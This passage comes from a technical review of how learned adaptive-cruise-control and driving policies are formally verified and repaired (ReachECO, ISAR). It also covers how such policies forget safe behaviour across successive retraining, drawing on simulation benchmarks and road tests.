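The researchers then checked whether a neural network obeyed the rule for every gap up to 100 m and every relative speed up to 200 m/s in either direction. Their larger network, with four layers of 64 units, chose unsafe actions for about 3% of inputs. The verification tool took between 87 and 300 seconds, depending on its settings, to list every region where this happened. Kresse and colleagues later tested a network from this study, apparently the original version, and it crashed in 12.7% of 1,000 drives. A small share of bad inputs can cause many crashes because each drive passes through many states.

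Teuber and colleagues then trained the network further, starting about 13% of the drives in the regions where it had failed. After two rounds, the only unsafe states left had gaps of at most 8 cm and nearly equal speeds. A real car using ACC should never be that close to another car, but the guarantee still requires a backup, such as emergency braking, for those states.

Checking the retrained network took between 70 and 277 seconds and again covered every input. The check would therefore have found any new unsafe action, even in states that the original network handled well, whereas a sample of drives could miss one. The researchers did not need to prove the rule again, so checking a network after every update would be practical at this scale. The check covers only safety, so the retrained network could have passed it while making the ride less comfortable.

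Reachability tools did much worse on this task at the time. The researchers tried four of them on 0.009% of the same states. Only one succeeded, and it took 711 seconds to show that the car was safe for 0.1 seconds. The half-second result from 2026 concerns a different ACC benchmark, but it suggests the tools have improved a lot.

### ISAR and the starting states that already succeed

Santa Cruz, Ferlez and Shoukry (2021) warn in *Safe-by-Repair* that repeated training and checking may never lead to a successful proof, because each round can achieve one safety property by undoing another.

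Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, treat this as a problem of repair under a constraint. Their algorithm, Incremental Simulated Annealing Repair (ISAR), tries to fix as many failures as possible without losing any existing proof:

1. Divide the starting states into small regions and run a verifier on each one.
2. Simulate 100 random starts in every region. Protect the regions that passed verification, and list those with at least one failed start for repair.
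3. Pick the listed region that is closest to succeeding and make small random changes to the network's weights. Keep a change if it improves the results there, and occasionally even if it does not, but reject it if any simulated start in a protected region now fails.
4. Protect every region that no longer has failures, then move on to the next.
5. Run the verifier on all regions again at the end.

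The researchers tested ISAR on two tasks, neither of which involves car-following. In one, an underwater vehicle must stay between 10 and 50 m from a pipe for 30 seconds. In the other, Mountain Car, a car with a weak engine must build up speed to climb out of a valley. For comparison, they ran the same random search without protecting anything.

| | Underwater vehicle | Mountain Car |
|---|---|---|
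| Regions | 2,000 | 900 |
| Verified before repair | 141 | 366 |
| With failures before repair | 896 | 523 |
| Failing regions repaired by ISAR | 730 (81.4%) | 123 (23.5%) |
| Verified regions lost by ISAR | 0 | 0 |
| Verified after ISAR | 173 | 469 |
| Failing regions repaired without protection | 730 (81.4%) | 189 (36.1%) |
| Verified regions lost without protection | 9 | 29 |

Protection left no additional regions unrepaired on the underwater task, but it left 66 more unrepaired on Mountain Car. A third method, which followed the gradient instead of changing weights at random, found no acceptable change on either task.

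A region counts as repaired if all 100 simulated starts succeed, which is weaker than a proof. By the rule of three, up to about 3% of the starts in any one repaired region could still fail. ISAR repaired 730 regions on the underwater task, but the number of verified regions rose by only 32.

A region can lose its proof without failing. After the unprotected search on the underwater task, 166 regions had failures, the same number that the search had left unrepaired. The nine regions that lost their proofs therefore had no observed failures, and the policy may still be safe there. On Mountain Car, however, the unprotected search left 334 of the original failing regions unrepaired, but 363 regions had failures afterwards, so 29 of them were new. At most 11 of these 29 could have been regions without a proof, so at least 18 verified regions began to fail.

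ISAR does not protect regions that showed no failures before the repair but did not pass verification either. Mountain Car had 11 such regions. ISAR left 400 failing regions unrepaired there, yet 410 had failures at the end, so the ten new ones must come from those 11. Unless the published counts contain an error, ISAR broke nearly all of them. This matters more on tasks where the verifier is conservative. On the underwater task, 963 of the 2,000 regions were unprotected.

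The verifier is also slow. On Mountain Car it needed about 33 minutes per region, or 490 hours of processor time for all 900 regions. ISAR runs the verifier before and after the repair, and each run would take about 12 hours on the 40 processors the researchers used.

In *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation*, Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2025) compared ISAR with five other methods, including further reinforcement learning and a run-time filter, on the same two tasks. Only ISAR kept every proof while repairing additional failures. They attribute the loss of proofs to catastrophic forgetting in the shared weights.

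### How ReachECO repairs a controller

ReachECO, which Kresse and colleagues published in November 2026, avoids shared weights during the repair. It works on controllers that divide the state space into cells and use a single action throughout each cell. The researchers used a differentiable weightless controller, which they can train like a neural network and then convert exactly into a digital circuit of small lookup tables. For ACC, the circuit compares the gap and the relative speed with 81 thresholds each, which gives 82 × 82 = 6,724 cells of about 2.5 m by 5 m/s.

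This makes reachability analysis easier, because the verifier knows the exact action in each cell and only has to approximate the motion of the cars. ReachECO alternates between checking and repairing:

1. Follow the sets of reachable states forward, splitting them at cell boundaries, until a set leads to a collision.
2. Look for another action that would keep that set safe.
3. If there is none, go back one step and look for an earlier action that keeps the car safe for one step longer. Keep going back until one works.
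4. Combine this repair with all earlier ones and change the controller.
5. Resume the forward analysis from the earliest step that the change could affect.

The 6 m example shows why the method has to go back to an earlier state. For simplicity, take a single state instead of a set. The car is 6 m behind its leader and closing at 30 m/s. It can brake at 100 m/s², but its policy coasts, so the gap is 3 m after one step and zero after two. ReachECO first tries full braking at 3 m. That prevents a collision in the next step but leaves the car 0.5 m from its leader and still closing at 20 m/s, so it crashes in the step after. No action at 3 m can prevent this, so ReachECO goes back to 6 m and replaces coasting with full braking there. The car then matches its leader's speed after three steps, with a gap of 1.5 m.

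ReachECO can also reuse information from such failures. If every available action from a state leads to a collision or to a state already known to make one unavoidable, the method adds that state to its estimate of the unavoidable-collision set. Later searches can reject an action that leads there without simulating the crash again. On a smaller version of the task, with gaps up to 30 m, this cut the average time for verification and repair from 163 to 29 seconds. Giving ReachECO the exact set from the start reduced the average to 3 seconds.

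Repairs can conflict because each cell has only one action. The repair for one failure may require hard braking in a cell where the repair for another requires gentler braking. ReachECO passes all the requirements to a constraint solver, which looks for one set of actions that satisfies them and stays close to the original controller. If no such set exists, ReachECO moves some of the conflicting repairs to earlier points in time.

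Some of the collisions that the forward analysis finds are false alarms. To save time, the analysis merges sets that fall into the same cell, and the merged set can include states that no car would reach. When a merged set leads to a collision, ReachECO repeats that part of the calculation without merging. If the collision disappears, ReachECO does not change the controller.

The repair is a small circuit beside the original controller. It stores a correction for each changed cell and adds it to the controller's output when the car is in that cell, and it adds zero everywhere else. The repair resembles a safety filter calculated in advance, so the car does not need to predict collisions while driving.

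Kresse and colleagues prove that if ReachECO returns a controller as safe, that controller is safe in the model. They also prove that the procedure always ends, though possibly without a repair. If it tries every possible action, it finds a repair whenever one exists that its approximations can verify.

A patch can change a drive even in cells where it leaves the action unchanged. If it makes the car brake earlier, for example, the car passes through different states for the rest of the drive. ReachECO therefore rechecks the whole controller from the starting set. This check does not cover drives that start outside the set, so a patch could in principle make one of them worse.

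### Results on five ACC controllers

For the main ACC experiment, Kresse and colleagues trained five controllers with different random seeds. The starting states had gaps of up to 100 m and covered about 96% of the states in that range from which an approaching car can still avoid a crash. Before repair, the controllers crashed in 12.2% to 33.4% of 1,000 simulated drives, averaging 24.6%. ReachECO repaired all five and verified them for drives of any length. None of them crashed in the same test afterwards, so all the earlier crashes had been avoidable.

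The mean reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. A crash carries a 2,000-point penalty and ends the drive. If the original controllers scored about 3,861 in their safe drives and about −2,000 in the rest, their mean would have been roughly 2,420, close to the actual 2,434. Nearly all of the gain therefore seems to come from preventing crashes, and the repair probably had little effect on comfort in drives that were already safe.

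The researchers compared ReachECO with several other methods. Two of them fine-tune the controller by supervised learning, with full braking as the target for each failure and the original actions as targets in safe states. The table gives the average change in action on the controller's scale of −1 to 1.

| Method | Knows the unavoidable-collision set? | Verified? | States with a changed action | Average change | Time |
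|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | yes | yes | 8.2% | 0.036 | 2 s |
| Supervised fine-tuning, same controllers | yes | yes | 96.9% | 0.324 | 25 s |
| Supervised fine-tuning, ordinary neural network | yes | yes | 47.8% | 0.036 | 29 min |
| Local patches, ordinary neural network | yes | not checked | 1.2% | 0.003 | 88 s |
| ReachECO, trying only full braking | no | yes | 12.6% | 0.057 | 19 s |
| Reinforcement learning with STLGym, ordinary neural network | no | no | 41.4% | 0.151 | 47 s |

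Supervised fine-tuning did produce verified controllers when the researchers supplied the unavoidable-collision set, although it changes the policy much more widely. The set is easy to supply for ACC with a leader at constant speed because a one-line formula describes it. ReachECO's ability to work without the set would matter more on tasks with no such formula.

The local patches changed the least, but the available verifier could not handle the patched network. The patches were also applied to a neural network that was already safer than most of the five controllers, so it needed less repair.

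### Changed behaviour and worse behaviour

The share of changed states is easy to misread. Kresse and colleagues count a state as changed if the controller's output there differs by more than one millionth, which on this task is 0.0001 m/s², too small for a passenger to feel. The share also weights every state equally, however rarely the car visits it. The reported 8.2% cannot be a share of the whole grid, because it corresponds to about 91 cells on average, which is only 1.4% of the grid.

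Fine-tuning the ordinary neural network changed the controller's action in nearly six times as many states as ReachECO did, but the average change over all states was the same. ReachECO made a few large changes, typically about 0.4 in a changed state, while fine-tuning made many small ones of less than 0.1. Engineers who have tested the old controller thoroughly may prefer ReachECO because it leaves most actions exactly as they were. If they mainly care about a smooth ride, many tiny changes could be preferable to a sudden jump at the edge of a repaired cell.

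Neither figure measures whether the controller got worse. A changed action need not cause a regression, and the proofs rule out regressions for every covered start in all three groups of verified controllers. Fine-tuning could still have made the ride less comfortable. The change of 0.324 in the five weightless controllers is large enough to be a concern, because the reward falls as actions get larger. But the comparison doesn't report the reward for the fine-tuned controllers, so it is unclear whether they lost any comfort. Reporting the reward for each method would show this better than the share of changed states.

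### Further reinforcement learning with STLGym

STLGym turns a formal safety requirement into a reward for reinforcement learning. Here the gap had to stay above zero throughout the drive, and the reward at each step was the smallest gap so far, divided by 100 m. Kresse and colleagues ran the method five times from the same trained neural network, for 200,000 steps each, which doubled the network's total training. They started 10% of the drives close to the point where a crash becomes unavoidable.

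Training was unstable, with the original reward falling substantially in some runs and both reward and safety varying from one checkpoint to the next. The researchers tested each run at ten checkpoints, starting the simulated drives close to the unavoidable-collision set. Every version crashed in some of these drives, so they did not attempt a proof of safety.

This is a useful warning about retraining without protecting old behaviour, but the comparison with ReachECO is uneven. The STLGym reward contains no term for comfort, so a fall in the original reward is not very surprising. The two methods also started from different kinds of controller. Although ReachECO did not receive the unavoidable-collision set in this comparison, the researchers limited it to trying full braking, which is the best response to an imminent crash in this model. STLGym had to learn this by trial and error. A fairer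 test would have kept the original reward, added the safety term and started from the same five controllers.

### Failures that simulated drives missed

Kresse and colleagues also tested ReachECO on Car2D, in which a simulated car steers around two obstacles. The original controller completed 1,000 random drives without an unsafe event, but it failed verification because the calculated set of reachable states touched the unsafe area after three steps. ReachECO took 42 seconds to change the steering in 39 of 40,000 grid cells, and the repaired controller passed verification.

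The failed proof does not show that the original controller would ever have crashed. The simulated drives almost never visited some of the repaired cells. The danger there could be real but too rare for 1,000 drives to detect, or it could come entirely from the approximation. In the second case, the repair made the controller easier to verify without making it safer. Simulating many drives that start near those cells would help tell the two apart.

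Teuber and colleagues found a clearer case of a danger that tests missed. They trained a controller to steer a simulated airship around obstacles in gusty wind, and it flew for 30,000 steps without a crash. They then verified the controller and found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the state space. These actions lead to a crash only after particular sequences of gusts, which almost never occur when a simulator draws each gust at random.

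The choice of starting set can matter as much as the method. In a spacecraft-docking task, one of three controllers that Kresse and colleagues trained was unsafe in 4.4% of runs from a wide circle of starting points. ReachECO verified it without changes because the proof covered a smaller area where the controller was already safe. Another controller passed every simulated run but needed changes in five cells before it passed verification.

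### Limits of the ACC proofs

The ACC model in both the 2024 study and the ReachECO experiments has only two state variables, the gap and the relative speed. The lead vehicle never brakes, so a proof in this model does not cover an emergency stop. The model also assumes that no other car cuts in and that the controller always receives the exact state. Akinwande and colleagues verified a task in which the leader does brake, but they did not repair a controller. Their proof is limited to 50 steps and applies to a step-by-step approximation of the cars' continuous motion.

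The braking limit of 100 m/s² also makes ReachECO's search much shorter than it would be for a real car. A car closing at 20 m/s can match its leader's speed in two steps at that limit, but needs 50 steps at 4 m/s². At the lower limit, the mistake that causes a crash may therefore come dozens of steps before the collision. Even in the existing benchmark, with gaps up to 100 m, some repairs required looking at least 11 steps ahead. With 11 possible actions per step, that allows about 285 billion sequences, so the researchers let ReachECO try only full braking when it did not know the unavoidable-collision set. If the leader can also brake, the search must allow for everything the leader might do at each step.

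ReachECO's exact patches also require a controller with a fixed action in each cell. Engineers who already have an ordinary neural network would have to train a new controller of this type to use the method, and the new controller might fail in different places. The number of cells grows quickly with the number of inputs. With 82 intervals per input, two inputs give 6,724 cells, while the five inputs that Dagdanov and colleagues use would give about 3.7 billion. ReachECO examines only the cells that the car can reach, and it worked on a grid of several hundred million cells in the docking task. But that repair took up to about an hour per controller, and Kresse and colleagues say that handling more state variables is the most important remaining challenge.

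## Experiments on forgetting across successive updates

Formal verification does not yet work for most learned driving policies, so engineers who update one rely on the training method to preserve its old abilities and on tests to detect any loss. Testing is simple when the tasks are a fixed series. If a network learns to recognise cats and then dogs, a researcher can show it the same cat pictures before and after it learns about dogs. A driving policy is harder to test because its actions determine which states it meets. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning from Mistakes* that each update changes the states the policy will visit in later drives.

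An ACC policy that follows two seconds behind its leader at 30 m/s keeps a gap of 60 m. If an update shortens its usual headway to 1.2 seconds, the car spends most of its time about 36 m behind its leader, where the policy had little practice before. A crash after the update can happen because the policy now acts differently in a familiar state, or because it acts as it always would have in a state that it used to avoid. Comparing the old and new policies' actions in recorded states can detect only the changed actions. Detecting both causes requires new simulated drives.

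Most of the evidence on forgetting comes from tasks other than ACC, such as planning a path through city traffic, parking, merging and controlling robots. The training methods transfer to ACC because they work on almost any neural network, and tests can miss forgetting in the same ways. But the size of the effects does not transfer, because an ACC policy has only a few inputs and one action. We therefore cannot use results from city driving to predict how much an ACC policy would forget or which method would protect it best.

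### Replay, distillation and weight penalties

Replay mixes earlier training material into each new round, as Dagdanov and colleagues did with their starting states. In its basic form the loss, which training tries to minimise, is

loss = average loss on new examples + λ × average loss on stored examples

where λ sets how much the old examples count. Suppose an update lowers the average loss on new examples by 0.5 but raises it on stored ones by 0.3. At λ = 1 the total falls, so training favours the update. At λ = 2 the total rises. Replay therefore limits forgetting but still permits some of it in exchange for larger gains elsewhere.

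Distillation trains the new policy to keep the outputs of an earlier version. For a policy that gives each possible action a probability, it adds

λ × average over stored states of Σ p_old × log(p_old / p_new)

where the sum runs over the actions. The term is zero when both versions give the same probabilities. Suppose the old policy gives braking a probability of 70%, coasting 25% and accelerating 5%, and an update swaps the last two. Braking is still the preferred action at 70%, so a replay loss that uses only the best action does not change, but the sum for that state rises from 0 to 0.32. An ACC policy that outputs a single acceleration could use the squared difference between its old and new accelerations instead.

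Weight penalties do not need stored examples during later training. The best-known method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), estimates how strongly each weight affects the policy's actions at the end of a task and then penalises changes to the influential ones:

loss = loss on new task + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θᵢ* is its value after the old task. The weight's importance, Fᵢ, is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the policy's actions with respect to that weight. With λ = 1, changing a weight by 0.1 adds 0.02 to the loss if its importance is 4, but only 0.00005 if its importance is 0.01. Training therefore mostly changes weights that mattered little for the old task.

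Memory aware synapses (MAS) is a similar method that measures importance by how much the network's output changes when a weight changes slightly. Its loss is

loss = loss on new task + λ × Σ Ωᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where Ωᵢ is the average size of that gradient. Both methods measure influence and not safety, so a weight that makes a car tailgate can be as well protected as one that makes it brake. Local patches avoid the problem by leaving the original weights alone.

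### A parking test of replay and weight penalties

Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained a simulated car to park in perpendicular spaces, then in spaces at 25° and 50°, and finally in parallel ones. Each task lasted 500,000 steps. They compared three learning algorithms:

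- Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains on fresh drives by the current policy and then discards them.
- Soft actor-critic (SAC) trains on random samples from a buffer of the last million steps.
- Drama learns a model of the environment and trains a PPO policy inside it.

PPO and Drama lost most of their ability to park in perpendicular spaces soon after the first change of task. SAC kept it until about step 1.25 million, which fits the size of its replay buffer. Perpendicular parking makes up half of the buffer at step 1 million, a quarter at 1.25 million and none after 1.5 million. This kind of replay only postpones forgetting. At ten steps a second, the buffer's million steps cover 28 hours of driving, so a car learning on the road with the same buffer would overwrite its experience of snow long before the next winter.

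Nolle and colleagues also combined EWC with PPO. They measured forgetting by backward transfer, the average change in success rate on each earlier task from when the policy finished learning it to the end of training. Backward transfer was −0.904 with PPO alone, a drop of about 90 percentage points, and −0.764 with the best of five EWC settings, a drop of about 76 points.

When the researchers instead chose a task at random for each episode, all three algorithms did about as well as when they learned each task separately. The networks were therefore large enough for all four tasks, and the order of training caused the forgetting. Nolle and colleagues note that mixing tasks requires knowing them in advance. This matters less for ACC because engineers can mix every scenario found so far into each new round. A scenario is little more than a few starting values and a lead-vehicle speed profile,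 so engineers have no good reason to delete old ones.

### Five rounds of R²LPL

Gong and colleagues combine replay and distillation in R²LPL, a method that trains a driving planner on corrections of its own mistakes. Their planner chooses among 4,096 candidate paths, each four seconds long, in the nuPlan simulator, which recreates recorded traffic. A round works as follows:

1. Run the current planner through the benchmark's scenarios.
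2. Collect states from the four seconds before each collision or departure from the road. Add states with a time-to-collision (TTC) below 1 second, states shortly before those, and states where the planner behaved very differently from the recorded driver.
3. Score candidate paths in each state for safety, progress and comfort. Discard the state if no path is acceptable.
4. Train on the best paths, with replay and distillation on up to 4,096 stored corrections and a smaller share of the original training data.
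5. Update the memory with the most difficult and serious cases, balanced across types of scenario.

The third step removes many states in which a collision is already unavoidable, so the planner does not train on impossible tasks.

The table shows results on Test14-hard, a set of 272 difficult scenarios. Higher is better in every column, including the collision score. The last two columns refer to the full method.

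| Round | Overall score, full method | Overall score, corrections only | Collision score | Progress score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.67 | 60.67 | 75.55 | 94.81 |
| 1 | 71.64 | 71.29 | 91.36 | 74.68 |
| 2 | 78.63 | 75.37 | 91.54 | 87.78 |
| 3 | 80.70 | 76.12 | 94.85 | 88.87 |
| 4 | 83.00 | 79.51 | 94.49 | 90.16 |
| 5 | 83.52 | 76.17 | 93.20 | 91.80 |

After one round, when there were no earlier corrections to forget, the full method and the corrections-only version scored almost the same. After five, the full method led by more than 7 points, as would be expected if replay and distillation prevented forgetting. The corrections-only version also lacks the original training data, but leaving out just that data lowered the final score by less than a point. The comparison does not show how much replay and distillation each contributed, because no version used only one of them. Gong and colleagues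 give only one score per round, so part of the 3-point fall in the last round could be due to chance.

Between rounds three and five, the collision score fell by 1.65 points, so the system may have become less safe even though its overall score rose by 2.82, helped by better progress and fewer departures from the road. Over 272 scenarios, the fall equals between four and five scenarios. If five drives had newly ended in a collision and none had been fixed, McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.06, so even then the fall could be due to chance. The same fall could also be the net result of 20 new failures and 15 repairs. A table of which drives changed would distinguish between these cases. Without one, an engineer concerned mainly with collisions has some reason to prefer the version from round three.

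The progress score fell by 20 points in the first round, so part of that round's safety gain probably came from timid driving. Later rounds recovered most of the lost progress and kept the safety gain, which makes the overall improvement more convincing.

The training scenarios were also the test scenarios, so the scores measure how well the planner corrected known failures, not how it would handle new ones. Gong and colleagues checked for one simple form of memorisation by training the original planner on recordings of human driving in the same scenarios. This raised its score only to 60.79, so copying the recorded drivers does not explain the improvement, though the planner could still have memorised the corrections.

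During training, the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements whatever the planner did. In the reactive tests, a version of the Intelligent Driver Model controlled them, and the planner's score still rose from 65.25 to 78.38 with no training in reactive traffic. The planner had therefore not simply memorised the other vehicles' exact movements. But the tests used the same roads and starting positions as training, so they do not show that the planner can handle new places. Gong and colleagues ran the procedure separately on three sets of scenarios, and testing each final planner on the other two sets would have been a useful check.

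### Safety costs after a change of task

A policy can keep its performance on earlier tasks and still forget its safety limits. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem with constraints on both. On each new task, the policy should maximise its reward while keeping its reward on every earlier task within a tolerance of the best it reached there, and its expected safety cost within the limits for the current task and all earlier ones.

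The experiments use three custom benchmarks with simulated robots. In the first, a two-legged running robot called HalfCheetah loses a leg and later gets it back, with a change every million steps. The robot earns reward for running forward and incurs a cost of 1 on every step above a speed limit of about 3.2 m/s. The second uses the same setup with a four-legged robot. In the third, a robot arm must close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug.

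The next table gives HalfCheetah results, averaged over tasks and five random seeds. Forgetting is the reward lost when the robot returns to an earlier task, as a share of the reward range.

| Method | Final reward | Forgetting | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 |
| PPO with replay | 505 | 0.17 | 667 |
| Constrained policy optimization | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 |
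| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 1,554 | 0.28 | 831 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 |

EWC did not reduce forgetting here, and its safety cost was not clearly different from ordinary PPO's. Constrained policy optimization, which limits the expected cost at each update, had a low safety cost but forgot the most. Replay forgot the least, but only because it learned so little, and a robot that never learns to run also rarely exceeds a speed limit.

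Constraints do not always increase forgetting. Another constrained method, which adjusts its Lagrange multiplier with a feedback controller, had a cost of 577 and forgot no more than ordinary PPO. Retention and safety seem to be largely separate problems, so solving one may not help with the other.

Safe EWC, proposed by Coursey and colleagues, subtracts five times the safety cost from the reward and adds the EWC penalty. It had the lowest safety cost in the table and relatively little forgetting. However, the experiment did not include PPO with the same cost penalty and without EWC, so it is unclear how much EWC contributed. On the four-legged robot, Safe EWC again had the lowest safety cost but forgot slightly more than ordinary PPO.

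Coursey and colleagues also tried adding the cost to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. The results match those of PPO with EWC to the last published digit. They suggest that the penalty was too weak. A simpler explanation is that costs recorded during past steps do not depend on the network's current weights, so adding them to the loss would change its value but not its gradient, and would have no effect on training.

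Another version, Cost-Fisher EWC, gives less protection to weights associated with actions that have a high safety cost, so later training can overwrite unsafe behaviour more easily. Its safety cost on HalfCheetah was 6,294, about the same as with ordinary EWC, so making unsafe behaviour easier to forget did not teach the robot a safe alternative.

The robot-arm experiment shows that a change of task can increase safety violations even when the safety limit stays the same. When the task changed from the faucet to the button, the policy trained with constrained policy optimization tipped the mug much more than before. The same jump occurred when the button task returned later, which suggests that the policy had forgotten how to avoid the mug. Safe EWC avoided the jump but completed only 14% of its tasks, compared with 85% for constrained policy optimization. An average over all of training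 would largely hide such a jump, so engineers who retrain an ACC policy for heavier loads or wet roads should separately count the violations that occur soon after the change.

Coursey and colleagues measured forgetting by reward or task success and reported the safety cost separately. If a policy returned to an old task and earned its old reward by speeding, its forgetting score would be zero. Measuring how much the safety cost rises each time a policy returns to a task would apply their own definition more fully.

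### Safety limits that adapt to traffic

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) describes LILAC+, a method that combines training with a safety filter. Its limits on gaps, time to collision and closing speed depend on current and predicted traffic. They become stricter if traffic seems likely to change faster than the system has recently been able to adapt.

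LILAC+ also divides a safety budget among the remaining steps:

allowed cost per step = (remaining budget / remaining steps) / (1 + αR + β × max(0, ρ − 1))

R is the predicted risk, which rises with traffic density, aggressive driving and sensor noise. ρ is the speed of adaptation that the predicted change requires, divided by the speed the system has shown it can manage. α and β set the weights of R and ρ. With a budget of 5 and 100 steps left, the allowance is 0.05 per step in calm traffic. If αR is 1, ρ is 1.5 and β is 2, the allowance falls to about 0.017.

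Tomashevskiy tested LILAC+ on a simulated motorway merge with changing traffic density, driver aggressiveness and sensor noise:

| Method | Steps with a violation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.1 | 177.6 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.8 | 119.5 |
| LILAC+ | 1.6 | 109.7 |

Fixed constraints removed 97% of the violations. Adapting them, as LILAC+ does, removed about two-thirds of the rest and lowered the reward by another 8%. LILAC+ kept less clearance from other vehicles than the fixed constraints did, so it did not reduce violations simply by staying farther away. The experiments did not compare it with a stricter fixed constraint that had the same reward. In the ACC tests by Zhou and colleagues, a well-chosen fixed margin did about as well as an adaptive one.

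The traffic detector in LILAC+ reads the current conditions directly from the simulator. A real car would have to infer them from its sensors, and errors could make the limits too loose when the danger is greatest. The experiment measures violations in changing traffic, but it does not measure forgetting, because it does not test whether the policy drives as well as before when earlier conditions return.

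Training the policy cannot overwrite rules in a separate filter. Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine*, go further by pairing a learning controller with a verified backup that takes over near the safety boundary. The backup also replaces the learner's unsafe actions in the replay buffer with safe ones, so the learner can train on the corrections later. They tested the system on a pole balanced on a cart and on a real four-legged robot.

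### An early test with recorded car-following

In an older experiment, the closest to ACC, Chen, Tiu and colleagues trained a network to reproduce how recorded vehicles followed the car ahead (*Continual Learning for Adaptable Car-Following in Dynamic Traffic Environments*, 2024). They divided 20,724 recordings from Waymo and Lyft into fast, medium and slow driving and trained the network on them in that order. Because the network outputs an acceleration, they could also simulate its driving and count collisions.

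The table shows the mean squared error in the gap for the fast group, which the network learned first:

| Method | After fast | After medium | After slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 23.0 m² | 47.8 m² | 81.4 m² |
| EWC | 3.0 m² | 2.8 m² | 8.0 m² |
| MAS | 10.4 m² | 11.3 m² | 23.5 m² |

Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that EWC and MAS reduce forgetting. But the EWC network was already far better after the first group, before there was anything to forget. The penalty should be zero when there is no earlier task to protect, and all three networks had the same settings and random seed, so they should have been the same at that point and something else must have differed. Relative to each network's starting point, the error grew by a factor of 3.5 with ordinary training, 2.7 with EWC and 2.3 with MAS, so the advantage of EWC and MAS is much smaller than it appears from the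 final errors.

The EWC and MAS networks were safer than the ordinary network in this study, but the collision rates don't show that remembering more made them safer. After training on all three groups, the ordinary network crashed in 4.39% of the slow test drives, while the EWC and MAS networks had no collisions in any group. Slow driving was the last group, so the ordinary network had just trained on it and had no chance to forget it. In the fast group, the ordinary network's collision rate fell from 0.19% to zero while its prediction error more than tripled.

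### Test designs that detect or hide forgetting

In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) compared every update with the version already in service. They used nuPlan recordings to update two planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, on seven groups of scenarios in turn. They ran each of four training methods, including replay, with two random seeds and once more with the groups in reverse order, for a total of 24 runs across the two planners. The main test consisted of 56 scenarios from recordings that the updates had not used.

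None of the 24 final versions drove measurably better than the planner it replaced. On a larger set of 630 scenarios, all eight of the final versions tested scored lower than the original planner. Training on all seven groups at once recovered much of the loss but did not improve on the original, so forgetting was only part of the problem.

Gong and colleagues trained on corrections of the planner's own mistakes and tested on the same scenarios, whereas Li and colleagues trained on recordings of human driving and tested on scenarios from other recordings. Either difference could explain why Gong and colleagues' large gains look inconsistent with Li and colleagues' results.

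Backward transfer, the standard measure of forgetting, would not have shown most of PlanTF's decline. The planner's driving score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.135 on average compared with the original version. Backward transfer was only −0.007, which is indistinguishable from zero, because most of the decline was already present when the planner finished training on each group. Suppose an ACC policy handles 90% of cut-ins safely before an update on cut-ins, 80% immediately after it and 80% several updates later. Its backward transfer is zero, even though it handles fewer cut-ins safely than it did before the update.

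Many individual scenario results changed even though this average is small. Across the 12 PlanTF runs, Li and colleagues compared 576 results from just after the planner had learned a group with results from the end of training. A pass means no at-fault collision, no driving off the road or the wrong way, and at least some progress. The planner lost 116 passes and gained 117, so 233 results (40%) changed. Some of these changes are training noise, but two runs that differed only in their random seed disagreed on just 4 to 13 of the 56 scenarios (7% to 23%).

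Testing only the final version can miss damage that later updates repair. Training without replay on one group of scenarios, labelled as stationary in traffic, severely damaged Diffusion Planner. When that group came last, the planner's score fell from 0.823 to 0.318 without replay but ended at 0.828 with it. When the group came first, the final scores were 0.776 without replay and 0.786 with it. No examples had been stored for replay before the first update, so both versions suffered the same initial damage, and later training repaired most of it. A manufacturer that released every version would have put the damaged one on the road. Storing examples from the original training before the first update might have prevented the damage.

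Tests on recorded states can also be misleading. In half of the 12 PlanTF runs, the updated planner predicted the recorded driver's path more accurately than the original did, but it drove worse in simulation in all 12. Recorded states do not include the new situations a planner creates through its own actions.

Replay best protects performance on the kinds of driving it stores. Li and colleagues left one group, high-speed driving, out of every update. With replay, Diffusion Planner forgot little about the groups it had trained on, but its average prediction error for high-speed driving rose from 4.7 to 7.9 m. More than half of that rise came with the first update, when the researchers also changed which version of the network's weights they used, so forgetting may not explain all of it.

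Of the experiments in this section, only *ContinualDrive* counts regressions relative to the deployed version and compares them with the changes that a different random seed causes. The others report averages, in which a repaired failure or improved progress can offset a new failure.

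## Evidence from vehicles on real roads

Road tests can reveal problems that a simulator leaves out, such as delays in the engine and brakes. Researchers have tested learned speed control in real cars, but mainly to measure how closely a car follows a target speed or how much fuel it saves. Data from production cars cover far more driving, but researchers cannot tell from crash records alone how far people drove with ACC switched on.

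### A controller that learned while driving

Puccetti (2023), in *Self-Learning Longitudinal Control for On-Road Vehicles*, used reinforcement learning to tune the speed control of a BMW 740Li while it was driving. In the basic version, the algorithm learned a single number, the gain in this rule:

requested acceleration = gain × (target speed − measured speed)

With a gain of 0.5, a car driving 1 km/h too slowly requests an acceleration of 0.14 m/s². The reward fell with the square of the speed error and the square of the requested acceleration, so the gain had to balance accuracy against comfort. The car was not following another vehicle, so the task covered only part of adaptive cruise control.

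In the baseline test, the car drove at about 20 km/h on a straight, mostly level road, with small changes in target speed every 1.5 seconds. Puccetti added random accelerations of up to 0.5 m/s² to vary the data, and compared two ways of learning the gain. With a model-free algorithm, which estimates the value of actions directly from driving data, the gain settled in under two minutes. With a model-based one, which fits a model of the car and uses it to tune the gain, it took less than five. Both gains ended up around 0.5, the value an expert engineer had chosen.

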